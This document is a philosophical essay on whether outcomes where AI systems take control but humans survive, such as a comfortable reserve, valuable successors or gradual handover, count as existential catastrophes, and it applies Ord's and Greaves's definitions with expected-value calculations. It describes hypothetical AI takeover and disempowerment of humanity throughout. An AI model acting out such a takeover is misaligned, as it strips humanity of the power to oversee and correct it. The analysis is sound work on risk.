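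The IEET article objects to "permanent" for another reason. If civilization were severely crippled for billions of years and then recovered, the damage wouldn't be permanent, so it wouldn't count as existential. This objection is partly correct, but a temporary condition can do permanent damage. A regime that collapses after billions of years might leave most of humanity's possible future still ahead, in which case humanity's potential was only delayed. If too little time or too few resources were left, most of that potential would be gone for good.

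The word "permanently" excludes cases in which a huge amount of expected value is lost but humanity's later prospects are intact. Greaves gives an admittedly unrealistic example that she calls "short-lived astronomical suffering". In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people, more than the expected number who will live after 2200, and all of them live in constant torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and from 2200 onwards humanity's future is as promising as ever. The expected value lost could be as great as in human extinction. Greaves wants to exclude this case because the realistic scenarios people worry about aren't like it, not because the suffering matters less. In a sense the loss is permanent even here, since nothing that happens later can undo the torture. She therefore suggests asking, at every later time, whether a large part of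 the value of the future from then on is missing, as it always is in case 1.

### How large a loss is drastic?

None of the standard definitions gives a numerical threshold for the loss. Greaves writes that one might require a loss of 90% of expected value, but that 50% would also be reasonable. She thinks it is desirable for the threshold to be somewhat vague or arbitrary, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. Ord also leaves his thresholds vague, but requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The two parts of this requirement suggest different thresholds, since a loss of 60% would take away the greater part of our potential but leave 40%, which isn't very little.

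Convergence Analysis suggests changing Ord's definition to the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, which would favour the higher number. It would call smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes", but stresses that these can still be important.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for Forethought, uses gambles to make percentages of value more concrete. On its definition, a near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a coin toss between the near-best future and early extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future.

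We can adapt this method to case 1 by comparing life on the reserve with a gamble in which humanity either regains all the prospects it had before losing its influence or goes painlessly extinct. If a 50% chance of winning would make the gamble better than staying on the reserve, humanity has lost more than half of the original value. If a 10% chance would be enough, it has lost more than 90%.

Many people would reject both gambles, and perhaps think it monstrous to risk billions of good lives. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later Forethought paper, describes a similar intuition about a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace. According to common sense, a guarantee of this utopia would be at least as good as a 0.1% chance of any better future, with extinction otherwise. Someone who relies on such intuitions may conclude that the loss in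 case 1 isn't drastic.

The argument that the curtailment would be drastic is based on scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that our civilization could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, and a comfortable life on one planet would achieve a tiny fraction of that.

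This comparison exaggerates the loss, because humanity was never guaranteed the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that a very low score on one factor makes the total very low. In their toy model with five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03 and a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. If we measured losses from the 99.9th percentile, an average future under full human control would fall more than 90% short.

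Expected value is a fairer starting point, but case 1 is still a drastic loss if value grows with scale. Even a 1% chance of filling a single galaxy with good lives would be worth vastly more than one happy planet. The loss in case 1 is then far above 90%, so we don't need to choose an exact threshold for "drastically".

For the other cases, the number matters to different degrees:

| Case | Does the choice between 50% and 90% matter? |
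|---|---|
| **1. Comfortable reserve** | No, if value grows with scale. It may matter if one planet of good lives already contains a large share of the possible value. |
| **2. Valuable successors** | Only if something missing, such as human self-government, accounts for between 50% and 90% of the value |
| **3. Miserable subjects** | No, unless the rulers flourish or use the rest of the future well |
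| **4. Small ruling group** | Yes, if the group uses some of its resources well and wastes the rest |
| **5. Slim chance of recovery** | As case 1, but a threshold above 98% could exclude it |
| **6. Gradual loss** | As case 1 for the end state, but a lower threshold puts the catastrophe at an earlier stage |

Case 4 depends most on the threshold for a "drastic" loss, because a ruling group could do almost anything. If it used 30% of the available resources as well as humanity would have done and wasted the rest, the loss would be 70%, which is drastic by only one of Greaves's two thresholds.

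In Case 2, by contrast, most people who disagree do so by more than a few percentage points. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a peaceful way to reach something like it. Society gives digital beings full rights, including the vote, and their population grows so fast that they soon control most of how society works. They say this might lose almost everything worthwhile if human values have some distinctive importance, but someone who sees no such importance might find no loss at all. Changing the threshold from 50% to 90% won't resolve this disagreement.

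### Do futures divide into good and worthless?

The exact threshold would hardly matter if almost every possible future were either close to the best or close to worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom as writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when many plausible futures lie in between.

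*Beyond Existential Risk* calls the idea that futures divide in this way "Dichotomy". Stated precisely, Dichotomy is the claim that the difference intelligent life descended from humans makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either near zero or very high, and that nothing we do can produce an outcome in between. The paper argues against Dichotomy, but accepts that some futures with human survivors have almost no value. In one of its examples of an existential catastrophe, a misaligned superintelligence disempowers humanity and creates such a future, but keeps *Homo sapiens* alive in the way that we conserve giant pandas. This is very close to case 1, apart from the comfort of the survivors.

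The paper considers three arguments for Dichotomy, and they don't all classify case 1 the same way. One is that any reasonably good civilization will keep improving, so a society able to achieve 1% of the possible value will eventually achieve 90%. The paper objects that a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it. The AI systems in case 1 are already indifferent to what is good, so they have no reason to improve in this way. If the argument worked, case 1 would be among the nearly worthless futures.

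Another argument is that value has an upper limit, which a pleasant and fairly modest society could almost reach. Futures would still divide sharply into good and bad, but case 1 could be among the good ones, because billions of people live well in it. Someone who accepted this argument might confidently deny that case 1 is an existential catastrophe.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many plausible views make a good future so easy to reach. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of alien civilizations, humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total. Within that small range, value grows almost in proportion to resources, as it would without a limit. The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. But if we also add up good and bad things separately, one star system's worth of bad things could cancel more than half the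 value of a civilization spanning all the reachable stars. A few views avoid both results, but they find those views implausible for other reasons.

The remaining argument is that the best uses of resources are more than a thousand times better than almost all other likely uses. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on whether this is true. If it is, case 1 is nearly worthless compared with the best uses, but so are most futures in which humans keep control and use their resources in ordinary ways, so humanity might seem to have had little to lose.

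That would follow only if people were unlikely to find the best uses. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, compares the problem to building an aeroplane. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them. People who still had influence could likewise aim for an extremely good future, even if they would never reach it by accident. In case 1, everyone who might have aimed for it is powerless, so the potential they lost may have been large after all.

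*Beyond Existential Risk* also makes two general objections to Dichotomy. First, different groups may divide up space, and some may use their share far better than others, so the total value could fall anywhere between worthless and excellent. Second, we are uncertain whether futures divide sharply, and averaging a distribution that has two peaks with one that is spread out puts plenty of probability in the middle.

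Intermediate losses are harder to classify. Suppose the AI systems in case 1 leave humans 30% of the reachable galaxies instead of one planet, and humans use them as well as they would have used the rest. If value grows in proportion to resources, and humanity would otherwise have had all the galaxies, the loss is 70%. Humans might have no say over most of the universe and still run a civilization far larger than today's. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on how large a loss must be to count as drastic, and nobody has set that threshold.

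The paper also questions singling out drastic losses. In its example, forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from biological terrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would make civilization 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future would be worth 100 without either loss, forming the government gives an expected value of 95, while accepting the risk gives 99. Because a 5% loss isn't drastic, someone who cared only about preventing existential catastrophes would still form the government, even though this makes the future worse in expectation.

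## Testing the case against Ord's unrecoverable dystopia

In *The Precipice*, Ord defines existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential, as Bostrom does, but he classifies outcomes by which features of the future have become permanent. A world without humans is extinction, and a world without civilization is an unrecoverable collapse. An unrecoverable dystopia still has a civilization, but one "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

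In a 2020 podcast interview, Ord described humanity's possible futures as a vast cloud of paths. Extinction leaves a single path, because nobody is left to make choices. After a collapse, people have only a few poor options. He gave Fitch the example of a ruined environment in which the survivors could never be more than foragers. In a dystopia, civilization gets stuck in a bad corner of the cloud, perhaps because of its economic or political system.

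In all six test cases, humans survive and some kind of civilization continues, so dystopia is the only one of Ord's three types that could apply. But the word "dystopia" suggests misery, and the humans live well in four of the six cases.

### Who wants the dystopia?

Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. According to the EA Forum's page on dystopia, he calls them undesired if nobody wants them, enforced if some do, and desired if most do.

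Enforced dystopias are the familiar kind. Examples include Ord's "world in chains" and two cases listed on the EA Forum, George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and, on a local scale, North Korea.

The EA Forum uses a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander to explain how an undesired dystopia could last. In it, a society has two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and if anyone breaks either rule, everyone else must unite to kill that person. Every citizen hates the system, but anyone who defies it alone will die. In its account of Ord's categories, the book-summary service Shortform gives the more realistic example of a race to cut costs that leaves most people in bleak conditions on extremely low wages.

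Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's examples of desired dystopias. People might never recognise some important form of harm or injustice, and so keep inflicting it. They might commit themselves permanently to one fundamentalist religion. Or they might deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that can't feel, without realising what they were losing.

The subdivision is useful for thinking about how a dystopia keeps going, but it's a poor guide to how bad the dystopia is, because a dystopia can move from one group to another without getting any better. Shortform describes a small totalitarian regime that uses AI to indoctrinate people and suppress dissent. If the indoctrination worked completely, most people would want the regime, and an enforced dystopia would become a desired one.

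### What Ord says about AI control

The online post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces Ord's discussion of AI from his chapter on future risks. After describing how an AI system might seize power, Ord writes that this "needn't involve the extinction of humanity" but could easily be an existential catastrophe. Humanity would have permanently given up control over its future, which would then depend on how a small number of people had set up the system. With luck, the outcome might be good or decent, but it could just as easily be a deeply flawed or dystopian future that lasts forever.

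Ord therefore doesn't put human survival under AI control into any one of his three types, and dystopia is only one of several ways it might turn out. The passage seems to say that losing control is so dangerous because people can no longer correct whatever the AI system does with the future. It could also be read as saying that losing control is catastrophic in itself, since Ord mentions the loss immediately after calling the outcome a possible existential catastrophe, but then it would be strange for him to allow for a good outcome.

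The phrase "deeply flawed or dystopian" may imply that a future can be deeply flawed without being dystopian. If so, such a future has no obvious place among the three types when humans and civilization both survive. But Ord may be using "dystopian" in its everyday sense here. He says in the book's introduction that he ruthlessly removed jargon and defensive qualifications to reach a wide readership, so we shouldn't infer much from one adjective.

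The word "decent" is harder to dismiss. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord as saying that if our potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilization, merely locking in that state would be an existential catastrophe. Most people would call a future at least decent if everyone in it forever lived as well as people in the richer countries do now. Some of the lucky outcomes of an AI takeover might therefore be existential catastrophes by Ord's standard.

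Ord also mentions two works of fiction in which an attempt at utopia goes wrong because it leaves out a crucial value. He cites Huxley's *Brave New World* for its shallowness and Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands* for its disempowerment. In Williamson's story, robots protect people from harm so thoroughly that people have almost nothing left to do. An AI system with an imperfect copy of our values would try to create worlds like these and make them permanent. Ord calls this "something of a best-case scenario" because it assumes that the system's builders were at least trying to give it human values.

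People in *With Folded Hands* live more restricted lives than those in case 1, but in both they are safe and powerless. The machines differ more, since Williamson's robots are devoted to human welfare as they understand it, while the AI systems in case 1 are indifferent to human values and leave people comfortable for some other reason.

Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), a shortened extract from the book, keeps the comparison with the two stories but omits the passage about a takeover that humans survive. Someone who knows only the extract could easily conclude that Ord worries about AI mainly because it might kill everyone.

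Elsewhere in the chapter, Ord describes a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future", in which people hand more and more power to AI systems that increasingly shape the future around inhuman values. This scenario closely resembles case 6, and Ord doesn't assign it a type either. He dates catastrophes with delayed effects, such as climate change, by their point of no return, and case 6 would naturally be dated the same way.

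That moment could pass without anyone noticing. Convergence Analysis argues that an existential catastrophe may not look catastrophic, and cites Christiano's description of a world that goes wrong without a single point at which people agree it has.

### Sorting cases 2, 3 and 4

Case 3, in which humans live badly under permanent rule, fits the category easily. If the rulers are people who want to keep their position, it is an enforced dystopia. If they are AI systems, it is still an unrecoverable dystopia, but the subtype is less clear because it depends on whether the wishes of AI systems count.

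An exception is the version in which conscious AI rulers flourish across the galaxy while oppressing the humans on Earth. Ord's description combines "a terrible form" with "little or no value", which usually go together. In this version the form is terrible for every human, but the future as a whole contains a great deal of value. Case 1 has the opposite combination, since its form is not terrible for humans but the future as a whole has little or no value.

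In case 4, the small ruling group might run a brutal regime, which would be an enforced dystopia. The group might instead keep everyone content while wasting almost all of the future's potential, which would be a desired dystopia if most people supported it. If the group used the future well and shared the benefits, there would be no dystopia in Ord's sense, although many people would object to having no say.

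The ruling group also differs from the designers in Ord's takeover scenario. The designers' choices determine what the AI system does, but once it has taken over, they are as powerless as everyone else. The rulers in case 4 continue to direct the AI, so even if they hold power permanently, they could change how they use it. To call case 4 an unrecoverable dystopia, we have to believe that the rulers and whoever inherits their power will almost certainly never use it to make the future much better.

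Ord's podcast interview gives a test for case 2. He said he would include digital successors in humanity if they were the kind of beings that could realise one of the best paths open to us. He compared a good transition of this kind to a caterpillar becoming a butterfly. But he wouldn't include a successor with "very little value".

Many possible successors fall between these two descriptions. An AI civilization could be conscious and happy but lack the curiosity, love or variety that the best futures would contain. The successors in case 2 flourish, so that future has far more than "little or no value" and isn't a dystopia in Ord's sense. The description of case 2 leaves open whether they could realise one of the *best* paths.

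Ord also said that other beings will inherit the future only if we want them to, and that if this choice turns out to be catastrophic, future generations can prevent that risk. That is reassuring only while people still have the choice, and the humans in case 2 no longer do. They were fortunate that the beings who took over had lives worth having.

### Is the comfortable reserve a dystopia?

Most people would probably hesitate to call case 1 a dystopia. Billions of people live well there, and the AI systems can't suffer because they feel nothing. People do call *Brave New World* a dystopia even though its citizens are mostly content, but those citizens are drugged and conditioned, and nothing in case 1 requires that.

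Whether case 1 destroys humanity's long-term potential is a separate question, and several of Ord's remarks suggest that it does. In the podcast interview, he accepted that an existential catastrophe need not be bad for the people alive when it happens, since we might all painlessly disappear at the end of our natural lives. He thought that almost every realistic scenario would be terrible for those people, but this is a claim about likelihood, not part of his definition.

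The loss also doesn't have to be total. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, Ord includes a permanent collapse in which "some very minor types of flourishing" are still possible. Calling billions of good lives minor sounds callous, but they are minor compared with a future among the stars.

Ord's remark about locking in the current state is the most useful for case 1. His example is a permanent decision to give up further technological progress. He admits that it may seem strange to call something a catastrophe merely because it is far from the best, and compares the decision to that of parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the decision may ruin the rest of their life. If freezing today's civilization would be an existential catastrophe, case 1 should be one too, unless the people on the reserve live vastly better than we do.

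The comparison with the child has a weakness. An uneducated child grows up and lives the narrower life, so the parents have wronged an actual person. In case 1, most of the people who would have enjoyed humanity's larger future will never exist, and some philosophers deny that we can wrong people by failing to bring them into existence. The people born on the reserve have a stronger claim to have been wronged, because they exist and have fewer opportunities than they might have had. But their loss alone is much smaller than the one Ord has in mind.

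In the interview, Ord also said we should protect the future because each generation has a duty to pass on what it inherited. This reason doesn't depend on people who never exist. The people in case 1 can still fulfill part of that duty, just as they can still carry on part of Adams's shared project, so someone who cares about the future mainly for this reason might see case 1 as a serious but not nearly complete loss.

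The verdict also depends on one's moral theory. The EA Forum defines a dystopia as a civilization "devoid of most value" and notes that different theories will therefore apply the word to different worlds. A classical utilitarian might call a world a dystopia even if everyone in it lived like the most privileged people in today's richest countries, provided nothing better could ever replace it. Someone who thinks preventing suffering matters most might see nothing catastrophic in a world of unconscious machines. Case 1 puts a comfortable human population next to such machines, so these two people would probably disagree about both the humans and the machines.

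Ord's view is clearly closer to the utilitarian's on this point, as he thinks the future could be far better than the present and that losing this possibility would be a catastrophe. By his general definition, case 1 is an existential catastrophe. His three types sort outcomes that already meet that definition, so the fact that case 1 doesn't sound like a "dystopia" is no reason to conclude that it isn't an existential catastrophe.

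The everyday word and the general definition come apart in other cases too:

| | Would most people call it a dystopia? | Does it destroy long-term potential? |
|---|---|---|
| **Case 1: comfortable reserve** | Probably not | Yes, if humanity could have achieved far more than good lives on one planet |
| **Case 2: valuable successors** | Probably not | No, if the successors can realise one of the best futures |
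| **Case 3: miserable subjects** | Yes | Yes, unless the rulers flourish or use the rest of the future well |
| **Case 4: small ruling group** | Yes, if most people live badly | Yes, if the group wastes the future and will almost certainly never change course |

### Does Ord need a fourth type?

Ord's types seem to cover every case if we take "little or no value" as the important part of his description of dystopia. Once humanity's potential is gone, humans have either died out, survived without civilization, or survived with it. Case 1 belongs in the last group, which includes every such future, however pleasant people's lives are.

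Ord's example of people who replace themselves with unfeeling machines supports this reading. He counts that world as a dystopia even though nobody in it is miserable and presumably no humans are left. It would be odd if the same machine civilization stopped counting as a dystopia because it had left one planet to a few billion people.

The example also blurs the boundary between extinction and dystopia. A world where machines have replaced every human seems to fit Ord's description of extinction, "a world without humans". He may call it a dystopia because a civilization continues and people chose it. If the same machines had killed everyone, most readers would call the result extinction, even if the two worlds were identical a thousand years later. The types therefore overlap, but the overlap doesn't leave any outcome unclassified.

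Case 1 raises a harder problem because it contains two societies, whereas Ord's three types seem to assume one civilization, which either survives or doesn't. Human society on the reserve is intact and pleasant, but the vast AI civilization beyond it contains nothing of value. In another version, the AI systems supply everything people need, and human institutions gradually disappear because nobody has any use for them. These people would have no civilization of their own, but it would be misleading to group them with the survivors of a collapse, who forage in a ruined environment. The types work better if "civilization" means whatever society is shaping the future, which in both versions is the AI civilization.

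The subdivision by who wants the dystopia works less well. If only human wishes count, case 1 is undesired when people on the reserve resent it and desired when they are content. If the AI systems' goals also count as wishes, case 1 could be enforced, because the systems maintain it against the humans' will, or even desired, if there are many more AI systems than people. The EA Forum's wording refers to the "actors" living under a dystopia, which allows all of these classifications.

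The subdivision is hard to apply here because in its standard examples people keep the dystopia going. They trap one another, a few of them dominate the rest, or most of them approve. In case 1, what people want makes no difference, even if they all agree. Case 6 may begin by heading toward an undesired dystopia, as competition pushes people into choices that few of them like, but by the end state they can no longer save themselves by coordinating.

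If "terrible form" instead means that life in the dystopia is terrible, Ord's list needs a fourth type, because Case 1 destroys humanity's potential without being extinction, collapse or dystopia. Bostrom's flawed realization or Kulveit and colleagues' relative disempowerment could serve as the fourth type, although neither was proposed as an amendment to Ord's list. They would define the type differently, since flawed realization depends on value and relative disempowerment depends on influence.

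Convergence Analysis also describes a category, distinct from existential catastrophe, in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. Case 1 doesn't belong there, because humans have no way to use the galaxy's resources, even though those resources still exist. The category better fits versions of case 4 in which the rulers could make far better use of the future at any time but don't.

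A type defined only by loss of influence would be too broad, because it would include case 2 and the good outcomes that Ord thinks an AI takeover might have if we are lucky. To exclude these, we would have to add that the resulting future has little value. But any intact civilization that permanently met this condition would already be an unrecoverable dystopia on the broader reading, so the new type would be a subdivision of the old one.

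That broader reading seems better because it fits Ord's examples and leaves no gap in his list. A separate label for comfortable powerlessness might still help in conversation, because people who hear that AI could lead to an "unrecoverable dystopia" will tend to imagine surveillance and prison camps. They may not realise that the phrase can also describe a future in which billions of people are safe, healthy and reasonably happy.

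## Calculating the loss of expected value

Ord's three types of existential catastrophe describe what remains afterward. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition requires only the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Anyone willing to put rough numbers on the possible futures can therefore calculate whether survival without influence qualifies, however comfortable or miserable the survivors are.

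### One regime, two catastrophes

In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example A, a totalitarian regime lasts until a supervolcano kills everyone. Nearly all the expected value is lost when the regime becomes secure, so the eruption causes little further loss.

However, if life under the regime was even slightly better than no life at all, the eruption still destroys all the remaining expected value, and therefore a large fraction of it. Both events would then be existential catastrophes, although the second loss is tiny by comparison. If life under the regime was worse than no life at all, the eruption would raise expected value.

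Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't draw this consequence for Example A, but they accept a similar one when the regime leaves a slight hope of escape. Humanity loses most of its expected value when the regime takes power. If that hope later disappears, humanity loses most of what remained, so there have been two existential catastrophes.

Humanity might instead escape and recover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential "eucatastrophe", an event after which there is much more expected value than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined the word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the origin of life was probably a eucatastrophe, and that the rise of intelligence may have been another if it wasn't inevitable.

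Greaves finds the idea helpful for describing a dictatorship that people overthrow against the odds. We can say that an existential catastrophe happened and that a eucatastrophe followed, without taking back the first judgement.

### The formula

Greaves turns the definition into an inequality. Leaving out her notation for whose probabilities we use and at what time, an event C is an existential catastrophe if:

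**E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])**

- **V** is the value of the future, on whatever view of value we accept.
- **E[V]** is the expected value of the future before we suppose that C happens.
- **E[V given C]** is its expected value on the supposition that C happens.
- **X** is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity.
- **α** is the loss threshold, a large fraction below 1.

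The left side is the expected value the future loses because of the event, and the bracket on the right is the expected value it would lose through immediate extinction. An event passes the test if the loss it causes is more than a fraction α of the loss from extinction.

Extinction has to appear in the calculation because a fraction of value needs a zero point. A temperature of 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10 degrees, since the Celsius zero is a convention, and the zero on a scale of value might be one too. Greaves avoids this problem by measuring value from extinction. Adding 1,000 to the value of every possible future, including extinction, would then leave all the differences and fractions unchanged.

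Her method also removes value that does not depend on us. If happy aliens live in a distant galaxy that we never contact, their happiness appears in every term and cancels out. X is painless, presumably so that the comparison measures the loss of the future and not the suffering of the people who die.

The formula works only if extinction would be bad. Suppose someone thinks the future will contain so much suffering that its expected value is −10, while extinction has a value of 0. The bracket is then negative, and at an α of 50% an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it causes a loss greater than −5. Every harmless event would qualify, because a loss of 0 is greater than −5. Greaves explicitly assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and says that people who reject this assumption would need a different benchmark.

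### The test cases in numbers

Suppose that extinction is worth 0 and a good long future is worth 100. Before humans lose their influence, there is a 60% chance of the good future and a 40% chance of a future worth 0. The expected value is therefore 60, and extinction would take away all of it. These numbers and the ones that follow are illustrative, and different assumptions would change some of the results.

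| Case | Expected value afterwards | Share lost | Catastrophe at α = 50%? | At α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Comfortable reserve** | 1 | 98% | Yes | Yes |
| **2. Valuable successors, worth 25** | 25 | 58% | Yes | No |
| **2. Valuable successors, worth 80** | 80 | None (a gain of 33%) | No | No |
| **3. Miserable subjects** | −10 | 117% | Yes | Yes |
| **4. Small ruling group, 30% chance of using the future well** | 30.7 | 49% | No | No |
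| **5. Slim chance of recovery** | 2.98 | 95% | Yes | Yes |

With these starting numbers, an event is an existential catastrophe at the lower threshold if the expected value afterwards is below 30, and at the higher threshold if it is below 6. The choice of threshold would matter for case 1 only if the reserve were worth at least six times as much as we assumed. Someone who thinks that billions of good lives on one planet are worth 40 would calculate a loss of 33% and conclude that case 1 isn't an existential catastrophe at either threshold.

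Case 2 could be a loss or a gain in expected value, because its description doesn't specify how much the successors' future is worth. If it is worth 80, it is a gain of 20, because humans had only a 60% chance of achieving a future worth 100, which gave them an expected value of 60. Compared with the best possible future, it would be a loss of 20%. The gain probably isn't a eucatastrophe, since Greaves requires a gain at least comparable to the expected value that humanity already had, and 20 is only a third of 60.

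In case 3, humanity loses more than it would by going extinct. The threshold is always below 1, so no choice of α can exclude an outcome this bad.

For case 4, suppose the ruling group has a 30% chance of creating the good future and a 70% chance of creating one worth 1. Its seizure of power reduces expected value by slightly less than half. If the group later makes an irreversible decision to waste the future, expected value drops from 30.7 to 1, a loss of 97%. On these numbers, the existential catastrophe is the later decision, not the seizure of power, even though most people lost their influence years earlier.

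All these percentages depend on the starting value of 60. Carlsmith points out that a definition by expected value requires premises about how good the future currently looks, which a looser definition can leave open. If humanity's chance of the good future had been only 3%, case 1 would take away 67% of the expected value, too little to meet the higher threshold. If the chance had been 1%, case 1 would take away nothing. Someone who is very pessimistic about humans may therefore not count their loss of control as a catastrophe.

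Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, raises a similar difficulty for calling a state "unrecoverable" when recovery is merely improbable. On some estimates, the risk of premature extinction is already so high that our chance of a great future is low. By that standard, we might be in an unrecoverable state today, without any takeover or collapse. Arepo would rather compare expected values directly than classify states as recoverable or unrecoverable.

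A small chance of a very valuable future can also account for most of the expected value. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of a future worth 10,000 and otherwise has prospects worth 60. The expected value is 159.4, and an event that removes only the 1% chance reduces it by 62%, to 60. In the online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, one commenter doubted that such a loss should be called a catastrophe. Another replied that existential risk has always been about losses like this, because settling the galaxy may be unlikely but accounts for much of the expected value. This commenter added that we normally want to count getting stuck without further progress as an existential risk, even if billions of people live good lives.

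That reply supports counting case 1, but it won't persuade someone who thinks reasonable people should ignore very small chances. Greaves uses expected value because it is standard in decision theory, but she invites readers who prefer another way of evaluating uncertain prospects to use that instead.

### Losing the last hope

In case 5, assume that humans who regain their influence will create the good future worth 100, and that otherwise they stay on a reserve worth 1. With a 2% chance of recovery, the expected value is 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 1, or 2.98. Entering this state removes 57.02 of the original 60, or about 95%.

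If the AI systems then repair the one flaw that humans might have exploited, expected value falls from 2.98 to 1, a loss of 66%. With α set at 50%, humanity has now suffered two existential catastrophes, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe, but with α at 90%, only the first counts.

Whether the second counts also depends on how good life on the reserve is. If the reserve were worth 5, losing the last hope would remove only 28% of the remaining expected value. With a 2% chance of recovery, the loss exceeds half only when the reserve is worth less than about 1.96. Under a brutal regime, almost all the expected value comes from the chance of escape, but life on a comfortable reserve can account for much of it, so the final loss of hope may not qualify there.

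The first catastrophe removes about 29 times as much expected value as the second. Someone who had to choose which one to prevent should compare these losses, because the label "existential catastrophe" applies to both.

If humans do regain their influence, expected value rises about 34-fold, from 2.98 to 100. This is clearly a eucatastrophe, but it doesn't show that the original loss was harmless, because nobody had good reason to expect the recovery.

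### A loss in six steps

In case 6, people give up their influence without anyone seizing power. Suppose this happens in six steps, each of which removes 30% of the remaining expected value. The steps might include letting AI systems run companies, then draft laws, then command the police.

| Step | Expected value afterwards | Lost in this step | Lost since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 60 | – | – |
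| **1** | 42 | 30% | 30% |
| **2** | 29.4 | 30% | 51% |
| **3** | 20.6 | 30% | 66% |
| **4** | 14.4 | 30% | 76% |
| **5** | 10.1 | 30% | 83% |
| **6** | 7.1 | 30% | 88% |

Only 12% of the original expected value is left, but no single step comes close to the lower threshold. About six more steps of the same size would bring the future down to the value of case 1. If we apply the formula to each step separately, humanity can lose nearly all of the expected value of its future without any step counting as an existential catastrophe.

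Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that people who study existential risk pay too little attention to gradual routes to catastrophe. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms like disinformation, surveillance and economic disruption slowly weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. The formula handles her scenario fairly easily because the trigger removes most of the value that the earlier harms had left, but Case 6 is harder because it has no trigger.

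Expected value after the first step already reflects how likely the other steps have become. If letting AI systems run companies made the other five steps inevitable, expected value would fall to 7.1 immediately, and the first step would be an existential catastrophe at an α of 50%. A loss of only 30% at each step therefore describes a society that still has a real chance to stop after each step but never does. This makes the result less absurd, since nobody could point to one decision that doomed humanity. But the people at the end have lost almost as much as the people in case 1, and it would be strange to say that no existential catastrophe had happened to them.

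### A loss that everyone expected

A takeover can also fail the test because people already expected it. Suppose case 1 was 95% likely, with a 5% chance of the good future. Expected value before the takeover was 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1, or 5.95. The takeover reduces it to 1, a loss of 83%. At an α of 90%, the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe, although it leaves humans in the same position as an unexpected takeover would. If the takeover had been 99% likely, it would remove just under half of the expected value and fail even the lower threshold.

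Extinction doesn't have this problem, because it always removes all the remaining value. An outcome can become too predictable to count as an existential catastrophe only if it leaves something of value, such as good lives on a reserve.

Greaves notices the same effect in an abstract example. When a bad outcome is almost certain, its occurrence lowers expected value only slightly and so may not count as a catastrophe, while avoiding it would be a eucatastrophe. With the numbers above, if humans kept their influence, expected value would rise from 5.95 to 100.

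We could reply that the catastrophe happened earlier. Perhaps a company released a system that nobody could control, making a takeover 95% likely. The release then lowered expected value from 60 to 5.95, a loss of 90.1%, which is enough even at the higher threshold. The later takeover only completed what the release had begun, much as the volcano does in Example A. This is a good reply when there was one such event, but if the risk grew through hundreds of small decisions, it faces the same problem as case 6.

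### Possible repairs

The simplest repair for case 6 is to treat the whole handover as the event C. Expected value is 60 before the handover begins and 7.1 given that all six steps happen. This 88% loss meets the lower threshold but falls just short of the higher one. If the handover continues until the future is worth only 1, the loss is 98%, the same as in case 1.

The formula allows this, because C can be any proposition about what happens. But Greaves thinks it natural to use "event" more narrowly, so that founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event and never founding one isn't. A handover that takes decades and has no clear beginning is somewhere between the two. Ord seems to rule it out, since Kasirzadeh quotes him as understanding a catastrophe to be a single decisive event and not "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Convergence Analysis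 reports that he looks for a point of no return in the case of climate change, and he would presumably do the same here. But in the six-step example the chance of a good future shrinks steadily, and no step stands out.

If we combine events, we also need a reason to combine those particular events. A war, a pandemic and a bad election in different centuries might together remove most of humanity's expected value, but it wouldn't be useful to call them one catastrophe. There is a better reason to combine the steps in case 6, because a company that profits from replacing workers can use the money to make the next step easier.

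The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes a similar difficulty with the precautionary principle, under which decision-makers should avoid choices with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Drawing on work by Johanna Thoma, she observes that each decision to deploy a slightly more advanced AI system may add very little risk, while the whole set of decisions adds a great deal. A regulator who considers one system at a time will approve them all, while one who considers the whole set would probably be cautious, and the principle doesn't specify which scope is right. Even a regulator who knows that the limit of acceptable risk is near may approve one more system, because the limit is vague and one more doesn't seem to make the difference.

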